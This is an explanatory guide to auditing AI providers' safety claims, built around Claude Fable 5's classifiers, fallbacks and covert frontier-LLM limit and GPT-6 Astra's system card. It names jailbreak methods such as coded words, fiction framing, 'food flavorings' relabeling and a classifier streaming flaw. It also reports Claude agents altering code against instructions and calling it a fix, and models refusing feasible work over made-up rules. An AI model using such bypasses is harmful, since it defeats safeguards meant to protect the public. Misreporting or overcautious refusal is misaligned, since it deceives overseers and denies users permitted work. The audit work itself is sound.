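# Checking whether an AI provider's safeguards match their published description

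## How a deployed system refuses, and what its provider publishes about it

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to large language models, the AI systems behind assistants like ChatGPT and Claude. Answers to some requests could help people do serious harm, such as breaking into a power company's network or growing a dangerous pathogen. The companies therefore build in safeguards meant to prevent harmful use, including training the model to refuse, automatic filters, and limits on who gets access. They also publish descriptions of these safeguards, which regulators, business customers and researchers rely on. But nearly all of these people can learn about the system itself only by sending it requests and reading the responses, and the provider can change it at any time without telling them. Verifying safeguards means finding out whether the system people use matches what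 its provider has published about it. That takes some knowledge of how the system handles a request before it returns an answer or a refusal.

### One request, start to finish

Two people can ask an assistant the same question on the same day, such as how a particular virus gets into human cells, and get different treatment because of what the provider knows about their accounts. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a statement on preparing its GPT-6 Astra model for release, describes a more conservative setting for accounts the company assesses as higher risk, on which the model refuses a broader range of cybersecurity help. Users whom OpenAI knows or predicts to be under 18 also get stricter limits, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the document published with the model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic loosens some safeguards for security and life-science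 professionals who apply and qualify. Its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* also mentions "account trust signals" but does not list them. A tester's results therefore hold only for the kind of account the tester used.

The question then reaches an input classifier. A safety classifier is a smaller model that scores requests or answers and triggers a block when the score passes a threshold. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to its recent models, and they cover everything the model reads, including stored memory, attached files and web search results. The student's innocent question could be blocked because of an attached PDF.

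If the request passes, the model receives it together with a system prompt, standing instructions that the provider or a business customer writes and the user normally never sees. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a study of how AI providers disclose changes after release, did not measure system prompts because outsiders cannot inspect the ones in production, so users guess at what they contain. In October 2026, game developers found that Claude refused to work on their projects, and one user posted what he took to be the rule responsible, a ban on recreating a specific existing game. Tom's Hardware found the text plausible but had no confirmation from Anthropic that it was genuine (*Anthropic's Claude AI blocks video game cloning and reverse-engineering*).

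The next layer is the model itself, which its developer has trained to decline certain requests. On its own, this layer can be weak against jailbreaks, which are requests phrased to get past the safeguards. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested an Anthropic model on jailbreaks that its classifiers had not seen in training. The model refused 14% of them by itself and over 95% with the classifiers added. Training has improved since then. On OpenAI's own set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for the company's previous model.

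An output classifier reads the answer while the model is writing it and can cut it off partway. This protection depends on how the system acts on the classifier's flags as well as on the classifier itself. During Sharma and colleagues' trials, one participant seemed to have found a jailbreak that worked on everything. The cause was an implementation error that a test of the classifier alone would have missed: the system kept delivering up to 128 tokens (word fragments) after the classifier had flagged the text.

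The student now gets a normal answer, a refusal, or a fallback, in which the system passes the flagged request to a less capable model. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, passes flagged biology questions to the company's Opus 5. According to Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, the line has since reached version 5.2. A provider could also weaken an answer without telling the user, as Anthropic planned to do on Fable 5 for requests about building frontier language models. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* traced that plan to page 13 of the system card. Anthropic soon told Fortune (2026) that it would make the safeguard visible.

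Monitoring continues after the model answers. For many conversations, Claude models since Fable 5 write a short assessment, hidden from the user, of the type of harm and its priority. The assessment is used in later review and doesn't block anything by itself. According to Anthropic figures reported in Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, the assessments on Fable 5 catch 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier flags and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Because the first two figures are measured against another classifier, they exclude harmful conversations that both systems miss.

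Abraham and Bucknall sort changes to such a system into three layers. The model layer holds the trained weights. The system layer includes classifiers, system prompts, search tools and the routing of requests. The surface layer covers differences between, say, the chat app and the programming interface. Most of the steps in the student's case took place in the system layer, which a provider can alter without changing the model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the company sells the same underlying model with classifiers to the public as Fable 5, and without them to a small group of approved customers as Mythos 5.

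### From written rules to a score

Anthropic trains its classifiers from a list of plain-language rules that it calls a constitution. Sharma and colleagues describe a constitution that sorts content into harmless and harmful categories. For chemical weapons, the harmless categories include explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications, and the harmful ones include acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. A language model with no refusal training then generates requests in every category, with harmful and harmless answers to each. The researchers create more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and applying known jailbreak techniques. They add machine-written attacks and ordinary harmless text, then fine-tune a language model on all of this data to predict each example's label.

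The classifier outputs a score between 0 and 1, best read as an estimated probability of harm. As the model writes an answer, the classifier estimates after each token *k* the probability that the complete answer will be harmful given its first *k* tokens, written p(y = 1 | t₁, …, tₖ). The system stops the answer at the first token where the estimate exceeds the threshold.

The written rules therefore only indirectly determine the classifier boundary, which is the division between what the classifier allows and what it blocks. The rules shape the training examples, the examples shape the classifier's scores, and a threshold on those scores determines what is blocked. Someone who had read the constitution would still have to test the system to learn where the boundary is.

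*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) later merged the input and output checks into an "exchange" classifier that reads the answer alongside the question. Attackers had learned to make the model call chemical reagents "food flavorings", and an answer written that way looks harmless without the question. To save money, the system also put a cheap classifier in front of an expensive one. In one version, the cheap classifier screened all traffic and sent about 10% of it to the expensive one.

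### Where to put the threshold

A classifier produces a false positive when it stops a harmless request and a false negative when it lets through a request within the forbidden scope. The ten requests below and their scores are invented examples for a classifier meant to stop help with biological weapons.

| Request | Score | Forbidden? | Threshold 0.70 | Threshold 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is a protein? | 0.03 | No | Pass | Pass |
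| Explain my blood test | 0.08 | No | Pass | Pass |
| History of the smallpox vaccine | 0.22 | No | Pass | Pass |
| How snake venom lowers blood pressure | 0.35 | No | Pass | Pass |
| How a virus enters a cell (homework) | 0.46 | No | Pass | **Stop** |
| Forbidden procedure, split into dull-looking steps | 0.52 | Yes | Pass | **Stop** |
| Safety manual for a virology laboratory | 0.61 | No | Pass | **Stop** |
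| Forbidden procedure, told as fiction | 0.74 | Yes | **Stop** | **Stop** |
| Forbidden procedure, in coded words | 0.88 | Yes | **Stop** | **Stop** |
| Forbidden procedure, asked outright | 0.97 | Yes | **Stop** | **Stop** |

At a threshold of 0.70, the classifier stops none of the six harmless requests and misses one of the four forbidden ones. At 0.40 it misses none, but it also stops the student's homework question and the safety manual. No threshold sorts all ten correctly, because the disguised request scores lower than the manual. Only a classifier that scored the disguised request higher than the manual could do that.

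Moving a classifier's threshold and retraining the classifier are separate acts, but from outside both look like a shift in what gets blocked. In August 2026, Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier on new data after rewriting the constitution to carve out benign uses. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in the company's own testing. On missed harmful requests, it says only that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful content. A cybersecurity update in June had instead made the safeguards stricter. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a retrained classifier blocked one reported bypass in over 99% of cases but flagged harmless coding requests more often. Both times, Anthropic gave a figure for the error it had reduced but none for the error it had risked or accepted in exchange.

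Anthropic also deliberately blocks some requests that it believes to be harmless, a range it calls the safety margin. A request gets through only if it looks very clearly safe, so a harmful request that an attacker has altered to look slightly more harmless is still blocked. In the table, a threshold of 0.40 leaves such a margin below the lowest-scoring forbidden request. A wider margin blocks more harmless requests but misses fewer harmful ones. A blocked homework question therefore doesn't prove that the safeguards differ from their published description, because Anthropic has announced that it will block some harmless requests, without saying how many.

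Providers often set a classifier's threshold by first deciding how much nuisance to users is tolerable. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs so that the classifier would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Their final design flagged 0.05% of live traffic in a shadow trial, or one exchange in 2,000. The version from a year earlier had added 0.38 percentage points to refusals. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's report at Fable 5's launch that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. That same week, the question "What is protein?" was enough to trigger one. Averages like these can be accurate even if a biologist's rate is many times higher, because most people never ask about virology.

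### What providers publish

No single document describes the whole system. The description is scattered over several, which different teams write for different readers.

| Document | Usually states | Usually omits |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | What customers may not do | Which of those things the system blocks |
| System card | Test results, risks and safeguards at release | How the full system behaves after later changes |
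| Safety framework | Capability levels that call for stronger safeguards | The exact filters on any one model |
| Help pages | Topics that trigger a block, and what the user will see | Precise scope and error rates |
| API documentation | The fields a refusal returns, fallback options, billing | Scores, thresholds, classifier versions |
| Changelog | New models and features, retirements | Many changes to classifiers, prompts and routing |

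Anthropic calls its safety framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind has the Frontier Safety Framework, and xAI has the Risk Management Framework. *Silent Revision* (2026) studies how these documents change and counts a change as material when it alters, among other things, a commitment's scope, threshold or strength.

System cards contain the most numbers, but these need careful reading. OpenAI ran the main safety benchmarks and the jailbreak tests in the GPT-6 Astra card on the model without its system-level safeguards, and it describes the jailbreak tests as measuring only one layer. It had a sound reason, which was to make sure the model behaves acceptably by itself, but ordinary customers do not use that configuration, so the scores cannot establish what the deployed product refuses. The card also includes a dated change log,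 which many documents lack. Its six entries for September 2026 cover corrected figures, reworded passages and new appendices, and none records a change to a production classifier.

Help pages sometimes describe the running system more closely. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* dates the biology update to August 6, 2026 on Anthropic's own apps and platform, with Amazon, Google and Microsoft's clouds "to follow". So for some time, customers using the same model name had different biology filters depending on where they had bought access.

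Abraham and Bucknall scored nine AI providers. Seven published quantitative safety results and six compared safety from one version to the next, but none published information that would let an outsider confirm that the system being served is the one described in the documents. One person did the scoring, but a co-author audited the evidence, and both searched for counterexamples whenever all nine providers scored zero on an item.

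### Evaluation, verification and audit

People use these words loosely, but the differences between them affect what a result can prove. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as any activity that measures or characterises the properties of an AI system or of the organisation running it. A researcher who sends 1,000 harmless biology questions and counts 40 fallbacks has done an evaluation, even if the provider never promised anything about the fallback rate.

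Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true. For example, Anthropic states that users see a notice whenever a conversation falls back to another model. To verify this, a tester would look for a switch that happens without a notice. One clear case would refute the claim, but even a thousand announced fallbacks would not prove it, because an unannounced one would look like an ordinary answer.

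An audit is broader than either. Brundage and colleagues define it as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to assure others that its statements are accurate or that it meets the relevant standards. For the most capable systems, they want audits to rest on varying degrees of "deep, secure access to non-public information". They argue that public material rarely gives the exact conditions of a test or shows whether a company softened or withheld bad findings. Several of these researchers work for organisations that assess AI companies and would gain from more auditing. Their argument still holds, as we can see by comparing what different people can see of a single block.

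### What a user, a customer and an employee can see

When the Claude app switches models, the user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered. If they turn off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead. Anthropic's help pages list the topics that trigger a switch in general terms and don't mention a score. Users can easily misjudge what caused a switch, because the trigger may be in a file or a search result.

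A paying customer who uses the model through the API, the programming interface, sees more. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a declined request returns a normal response with the stop reason "refusal", usually with one of five categories: cybersecurity, biology, frontier model development, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, or general harms. Anthropic gives the same stop reason to a classifier's block and the model's own refusal, so the category also helps to tell them apart. Fallback to a substitute model is off unless the customer asks for it, and when it runs, the response names the model that answered. The documented response doesn't include a score, threshold or classifier version, and Anthropic does not publish the default routing for each model. Once a conversation has fallen back, later turns that allow fallback can go straight to the substitute model for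 about an hour, so a tester who continues the same conversation may be measuring the wrong model.

The effect of OpenAI's monitor for unauthorised actions also depends on how the model is accessed. When the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the company's coding tool, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but on the API the task stops.

Employees with the right permissions can see most of what these accounts omit: the classifier's constitution and training data, the scores, the thresholds and the hidden assessments. OpenAI's internal monitoring of Astra alerts staff who can halt a workload. Anthropic measures false positives by category, and it charges API customers for early refusals in the categories where, as of September 2026, it finds few false positives. Customers can see the charge on their bills but not the measurements behind it.

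## Turning a published description into claims that can be tested

Providers write few sentences that an auditor could test as written. For example, Anthropic's help page for Fable 5 calls its blocking safeguards "intentionally broad", which no experiment could disprove. The auditor's first job is to rewrite such descriptions as separate claims, each precise enough that an observation could count against it, and to note the product, dates and account type each claim covers. Claude Fable 5 is a good practice case because Anthropic published several figures about its safeguards, changed them at least three times in two months, and briefly ran a safeguard designed to be invisible to users.

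### Fable 5 from June to November 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the model would pass certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (using one model's answers to train another) to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The same day, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) listed three categories of blocked requests for developers: offensive cybersecurity, biology and life sciences, and attempts to extract the model's summarised thinking. A developer who read only that guide would have thought these were the only categories.

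Anthropic disclosed a fourth safeguard in the 319-page system card, under which it would weaken answers about building frontier language models without telling the user. Willison (2026) reproduced the passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. The safeguard covered requests "targeting frontier LLM development", such as building the systems that train large models or designing chips for machine learning. Anthropic would weaken the answer by altering the prompt, adding steering vectors (changes to the model's internal activity that push its behaviour in a chosen direction), or retraining a small part of the model's weights. It estimated this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but it argued that a technical limit would also restrict the people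 most willing to break those terms.

Researchers objected within hours. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Anthropic also cited national security, with a spokesperson telling Fortune (2026) that the safeguards would stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to optimise their own chips.

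On June 10, Anthropic announced that it would keep the restriction but make it visible to users. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's developer account as saying that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 "starting this week" and that API customers would get a reason for each refusal. Anthropic explained that it had first chosen an invisible safeguard because it could ship one quickly with very few false positives, whereas a visible one has to withstand probing. The announcement did not include the time at which the old mechanism stopped, so an engineer who got a poor answer on June 11 could not have used the announcement to determine whether Anthropic had weakened that answer.

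On June 12, two days after the reversal, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that the technique exposed only routine defensive work. It tested eight other models, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier against the technique, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

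Anthropic changed the biology classifier next. It had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked so that people in other fields could use the model while it developed a more precise classifier. On August 7 it announced the narrower version and a drop of about 85% in biology fallbacks. Users asking about lab results or symptoms should now be switched to a weaker model far less often. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, which by August 7 was Opus 5.

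The invisible limit came up again in late November, when developers accused Claude of sabotaging their machine-learning work. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026), a repost of a ZeroHedge article, quotes Anthropic's Edwin Arbus, who replied on November 28 that "Claude has not been trained to sabotage work." He said that screenshots of an outdated system card were circulating, and confirmed that the hidden safeguards had run for the first two days after launch. *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, adds that he called them a mistake. It also repeats the 0.03% and 0.1% figures in the past tense, but they are identical to the estimates in the June system card and may be the old forecast restated. An auditor should not record them as a count of what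 happened.

Arbus blamed the new complaints on overcaution, saying that during long tasks Claude sometimes follows rules it made up so strictly that it refuses work it could do. Anthropic's own tests of Mythos 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.2, give this some support. In 63% of medium-difficulty sessions on open-ended research tasks, the model stopped without running the experiment. Anthropic had also disclosed that its training of both 5.2 models limits certain abilities that could directly speed up the creation of new AI systems. A session that ends early therefore has at least two published explanations, and a researcher can't tell from the unfinished work which one applies.

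The most detailed of the November complaints shows how weak the evidence from a single user can be. Jake Kozloski, who runs the matchmaking company Keeper, published logs in which Claude agents removed members' stated skin-tone preferences from the company's code, against instructions, and reported the change as a fix. He found it by asking a rival model to check whether Claude had sabotaged the code, which is a leading prompt. The logs document a real failure, but nothing in the case suggests a hidden safeguard. One of the people he invited to check the logs pointed out that Claude had told an engineer about the dropped preferences, and work on a dating app has little to do with frontier model development.

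### What independent testers measured

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how four organisations tried to measure Fable 5's capabilities. The safeguards repeatedly interfered with their tests, and the organisations' attempts to work around them produced some of the earliest outside figures on how often the model fell back.

Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of tasks, mostly science questions, in its Intelligence Index, a composite of ten tests. It counted Opus 4.8's answers toward Fable 5's score of 64.9, which ranked first.

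Vals AI published two sets of scores for Fable 5, one with Opus 4.8 answering the questions Fable 5 refused and one with every refusal marked as a failure. Marking refusals as failures lowered the overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it lowered Fable 5's score from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th. The difference implies that Opus 4.8 correctly answered nearly 38% of the questions. Vals AI also reported that Fable 5 refused almost all biology and cybersecurity questions. An auditor who looked only at the overall index would have concluded that the safeguards made no practical difference.

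Agents' Last Exam, which tests models on long, multi-step tasks, reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of them. The evaluators ran it in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which switched to Opus 4.8 partway through a task and recorded the switch in a separate log event instead of in the answer. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, compared with 15.8% for Opus 4.8. On tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8 partway through, the pass rate was 17.6%. The combined rate was 22.0%, but it would have been about 21.0% if the safeguards had diverted 35% of tasks. The evaluators must therefore have counted refused and diverted tasks differently, in some way the article doesn't explain.

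ARC Prize Foundation, which runs abstract reasoning tests, declined to run its verified evaluation on Fable 5 because Anthropic required every user of the model to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days. The foundation did not want its private questions on another company's servers, but it offered to publish results if it could test without handing the questions over. Safeguard auditors have the same problem, because a provider that holds their test requests could train a classifier on them before the next round of testing.

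None of these organisations drew its questions from ordinary use, so none of the results contradicts Anthropic's statement that most sessions involved no fallback.

### Sorting the claims by what would settle them

Claims about how often a safeguard fires require different evidence from claims about whether it works, so it helps to sort claims by type before designing any test. The table sorts shortened versions of Anthropic's statements about Fable 5.

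| Type | Anthropic's claim | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Automated checks run on every request | Production records showing a score for each request | A request in those records with no score |
| Scope | The frontier LLM block covers a narrow set of tasks | Blocks on listed tasks and none on ordinary machine-learning work | Repeated blocks on ordinary machine-learning work |
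| Rate | Fewer than 5% of sessions fall back | A count of all sessions over a stated period | The same count, if it comes out at 5% or more |
| Rate | Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% | The same biology requests sent before and after the update | A much smaller fall on those requests |
| Rate | The invisible limit affected about 0.03% of traffic | Anthropic's logs for the days it ran | The same logs, if they show a clearly different share |
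| Effectiveness | The new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases | Many fresh attempts with that technique on the live system | A success rate for attackers clearly above 1% |
| Notice | Users see every switch to another model | Records of which model answered, matched to what users saw | One switch without a notice |
| Process | Outside experts commented on the new biology rules | Dated comments, or interviews with the experts | Records showing that nobody outside was consulted |

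Claims that a safeguard exists are often easy to confirm in part. If a biology question gets a refusal labelled "bio", some biology classifier is running. That doesn't show that the classifier checks every request, because a request that passes looks the same whether a classifier scored it as harmless or never checked it. The invisible limit was harder to detect, and outsiders knew about it only because Anthropic disclosed it. A tester who asked about training infrastructure on launch day would have received an ordinary-looking answer, and would have needed an unrestricted copy of the same model to notice that the answer was weaker than it should have been.

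A claim about a rate can't be tested without knowing its denominator. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* gives Anthropic's figure for fallbacks at launch as under 5% of sessions. Interconnects quotes Anthropic as saying that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback, which is equivalent, so sessions are the right unit. A figure of 0.05% of queries is probably from a different measurement. Cunningham and colleagues' classifier flagged 0.05% of live traffic, but that was in a shadow trial of a research design. A share of sessions also can't be read as a share of queries. If sessions averaged 20 queries and each affected session had a single fallback, a rate of 5% of sessions would be only 0.25% of queries.

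Anthropic's 0.03% figure for the invisible limit is a share of all its traffic, most of which has nothing to do with building language models. If one request in 1,000 concerned that work, 0.03% of all traffic would equal 30% of the relevant requests. A researcher in the field could therefore have good reason to worry even if Anthropic's estimate is exactly right.

A relative figure such as the 85% reduction in fallbacks doesn't show the starting rate. It could mean a drop from 900 to 135 per 1,000 biology questions, or from 200 to 30. It also doesn't show which blocks disappeared. A classifier that blocked nothing would reduce fallbacks by 100%, so a test of this claim needs a second test on requests the classifier should still catch. The figure also describes Anthropic's own products, which got the new filter before the cloud platforms did.

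The "over 99%" describes a single technique. Anthropic distinguishes a minor jailbreak, which only gets answers to requests in the safety margin that are probably harmless, from a universal one, which opens up a whole class of harmful behaviour. Blocking one technique is no evidence that the safeguards block others. Even for this technique, the remaining cases matter if an attacker can keep trying. With a 1% chance of success on each attempt, and assuming the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Anthropic says that whatever gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. That may be true, but it is a second claim about effectiveness, and confirming it would take an expert to judge the answers that got through.

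A claim that users will be notified can be tested only once everyone agrees on what counts as notice. When Anthropic made the frontier LLM safeguard visible, it promised users that they would see the fallback every time. Bricken and colleagues describe an exception on the API. If an answer is streamed word by word and the classifier blocks the request before the first word, the substitute model starts answering and no event in the stream marks the switch. The final usage record still shows which model answered, so a developer who reads it has notice, but people using an app built on the API see only what the developer decides to show them. A fair test would therefore use two separate claims, one that Anthropic's own apps, where the company controls the screen, show every fallback, and another that the API usage record shows which model answered.

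Claims about process are the hardest for outsiders to test. Anthropic says it collected comments on the new biology rules from experts inside and outside the company, and checked the retrained classifier on harmful and dual-use content. It also reports that government researchers tested the cybersecurity safeguards and found them extremely strong. Sending requests to Fable 5 would not reveal whether any of this happened, because a classifier's performance does not establish how carefully it was developed.

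Before testing anything, an auditor can also check whether the document itself supports the claim. *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026) proposes a scoring method for this. A reader scores the document from 0 to 4 in eight weighted categories, including scope, evidence, safeguards and monitoring. Safeguards and remaining risk have the largest weights, at 18 out of 100 each. Each score is divided by four and multiplied by its category's weight, and the results are added to give the total. Samadi labels confidence in the evidence separately, because a well-organised document can rest on tests that nobody outside has seen. The framework is self-published, and Samadi describes the weights as approximate. The more useful part is probably its list of what to establish about a claim: what it is about, where it applies, which harm it addresses, what standard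 it uses, what evidence supports it, and what decision depends on it. For the "over 99%" claim, Anthropic gives the harm and the technique but not the number of attempts.

### One OpenAI claim, taken apart

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the company's cybersecurity jailbreaks when tested without its system-level safeguards. This is a claim about the effectiveness of one layer, the model itself. Outsiders can't confirm or refute it, because they can't switch off the other layers and don't have OpenAI's jailbreaks. If the public model refused 99% of a tester's attacks, the extra refusals might come from a classifier, and if it refused only 70%, the tester might have used better attacks. The comparison with the previous model, which refused 59%, is more informative because OpenAI tested both models on the same jailbreaks. The share that got through fell by about four-fifths,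 from 41% to 8.5%, which is good evidence of better training as long as the new model wasn't trained on those attacks.

A tester could replace OpenAI's claim with one about the product, for example that the public Astra on an ordinary account refuses to write working exploits for a fixed list of vulnerabilities. That claim could at least be checked, but OpenAI applies a stricter setting to accounts that it considers higher risk. Someone who sends hundreds of requests for exploits could well be placed in that group. Their later results would then describe a system that most customers never use, even if OpenAI did not intend to affect the test.

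OpenAI's commitments about its own conduct raise different difficulties. Samadi tests the scoring method on a promise in the Preparedness Framework to publish test results for major deployments, and information about safeguards when a model exceeds the "High" capability threshold. The promise gets three out of four for scope, because OpenAI partly decides for itself which deployments are major. It gets two for evidence, because it refers to evaluations without describing their methods. OpenAI may also shorten or redact what it publishes to protect safety or intellectual property. An auditor can check whether a report appeared after a particular release. If none did, OpenAI could reply that the release was not a major one, and the auditor would have little basis in the wording for disputing that.

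### What vague rules do to a test

A test of scope needs a list of requests that the safeguard should stop and a list that it should let through. The dividing line has to come from the provider's own description, which often contains more than one. In their launch guide for Fable 5, Bricken and colleagues say the biology category covers lab methods and molecular mechanisms, but a few lines away they say the model falls back on every topic related to biology and cybersecurity. The day after launch, the question "What is protein?" triggered a fallback for a reporter at Understanding AI. That looks like an error under the first description, unless protein counts as a molecular mechanism, but under the second it is what Anthropic had announced. The question got a normal answer soon afterwards, which neither description explains.

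The description of the frontier LLM safeguard also changed. In the system card, Anthropic gave pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure and chip design as examples. On the later help page for Fable 5 and 5.1, it dropped pretraining pipelines and added kernel development (writing the low-level code that runs on a chip) for "certain non-standard chips". Both lists are introduced as examples, so the change in wording doesn't prove that the safeguard changed. Anthropic also said in the system card that the vast majority of coding work would be unaffected. A spokesperson who talked to Fortune extended this to coding and machine-learning work, which is a much stronger claim because machine-learning work is what the safeguard blocks.

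Suppose an auditor writes 100 requests about machine learning and sorts them using the published description. Twenty are clearly within the forbidden scope, 60 are clearly outside it, and 20 are unclear. The system blocks all 20 requests within the scope, 15 of the unclear ones and three of those outside it.

| How the auditor treats the 20 unclear requests | Harmless requests blocked | Forbidden requests missed |
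|---|---|---|
| As harmless | 18 of 80 (22.5%) | 0 of 20 (0%) |
| As forbidden | 3 of 60 (5%) | 5 of 40 (12.5%) |

Both rows describe the same system. A critic could publish the first and call the filter badly overcautious, while the provider could cite the second and admit only a few misses. The auditor should sort the requests before seeing any results, and ideally have a second person sort them independently. The report should list the unclear requests as a separate group. The auditor would ideally also ask the provider to classify those 20 requests before the test. If the provider does, its rule becomes more precise; if it declines, the rule can't yet support a measured error rate.

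The same difficulty arises with the much longer documents in which companies set out how their models should behave in general. *SpecEval* (2025) automates testing against these documents by splitting them into individual statements, writing prompts aimed at each one, and using language models to judge whether the answers comply. Its central test is whether a company's model follows the company's rules when the company's own models are the judges. This is a low bar that a model should at least meet, yet across 16 models from six developers and more than 100 statements, *SpecEval* found compliance gaps of up to 20%. A gap alone doesn't show whether the model broke the rule or the judge read a loosely worded rule differently from the people who wrote it.

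*Stress-Testing Model Specs* (2025) tests the rules themselves. The researchers generated scenarios in which a model can't satisfy two reasonable principles at once and gave them to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The models' answers diverged sharply in more than 70,000 scenarios. Strong disagreement was a good predictor of a problem in the written rules, such as two principles that contradict each other or one that allows several readings. An auditor can use the same method on a small scale by giving several models a provider's published rule and the same borderline request. If the models disagree about whether the rule forbids the request, it belongs in the unclear group.

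The limits that Anthropic trained into Fable 5.2 would be hard to test even if the rule were more precise. Anthropic says the limits hold back abilities that could directly speed up the creation of new AI systems, but should not interfere with ordinary programming or conventional machine-learning research. Because these limits cause neither refusals nor switches to another model, a tester would have to give Fable 5.2 matched sets of restricted and permitted tasks and check whether it does worse on the restricted ones. The tester would not know how well the model would have done without the limits.

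## Establishing which system is being tested

Suppose an auditor tests an assistant in October and finds that it refuses far fewer harmful requests than its system card reports. The provider may have overstated its results, or the auditor may have tested a newer version of the model or a cloud company's copy with different filters. The October result is evidence about the system card's accuracy only if the auditor can show that both concern the same system. To show this, the auditor needs a chain of custody, which is a checkable link from the system in a published evaluation to the system that answers users.

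A model name alone rarely establishes which system is being tested. A snapshot identifier, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, refers to one fixed version of a model. An alias, such as gpt-5, stays the same, but the provider can switch it to a new version at any time. Customers who use the alias get each new version without changing any code. This is convenient for running a product, but it makes test results hard to compare because the version may have changed between tests.

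### What outsiders can confirm

Abraham and Bucknall looked for a chain of custody at nine providers that run their own APIs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They also scored seven companies, such as Amazon and Together AI, that host other developers' models. Their scorecard for providers has 29 questions on topics such as version names, changelogs, the retirement of old models and the traceability of safety evaluations. A single rater answered the questions using public documents and ordinary API access. A co-author audited the rater's evidence, but we don't know how often two raters would agree.

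The average score was 16.4 out of 37. OpenAI scored highest (23) and Meta lowest (8), though Meta's API was behind a waitlist for part of the study. The separate counts are more informative than the totals, which combine useful practices, such as giving notice before retiring a model, with the few properties that establish which system is being tested.

| What an outsider can find | Providers |
|---|---|
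| A version or date in the model's API name | 9 of 9 |
| A documented snapshot that customers can keep using | 5 of 9 |
| A list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 of 9 |
| A way to trace an API response to the evaluation of the model behind it | 0 of 9 |
| A content policy tied to a particular model version | 0 of 9 |

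Anthropic is the only provider that names the snapshot it evaluated, and it gets only partial credit. According to its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, it ran the evaluations on the final released snapshot. But some of the card's figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest results from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. A reader would have to work out which system each figure describes.

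An API response includes the model's name, but the provider supplies it, and an outsider can't check that the weights, system prompt and classifiers behind the response match those in the evaluation. An auditor also can't tell which revision of a content policy governed a model when the company tested it, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each apply one policy to the whole service.

Changelogs help less than their number suggests, because eight of the nine providers keep one but only two flag changes relevant to safety. The paper is inconsistent about how many providers document changes in the behaviour of existing models, giving "four of nine" in the text and 3/9 in the code beside it. All these counts measure disclosure, so a provider with excellent internal records could still score zero on any of them.

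### Where the chain breaks

Abraham and Bucknall count a chain as complete when the evaluation identifies a unique version, customers can still call that version, and the published method is detailed enough for someone else to repeat the test. GPT-5 doesn't meet the first condition, because OpenAI's system card gives safety scores for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, which are names for families of models. The API offers dated snapshots, but the card doesn't specify which snapshot produced which scores. An auditor could test gpt-5-2025-08-07 and get a repeatable result. But if that result differed from the card, OpenAI could reply that the card describes another version, and no public document would settle the matter.

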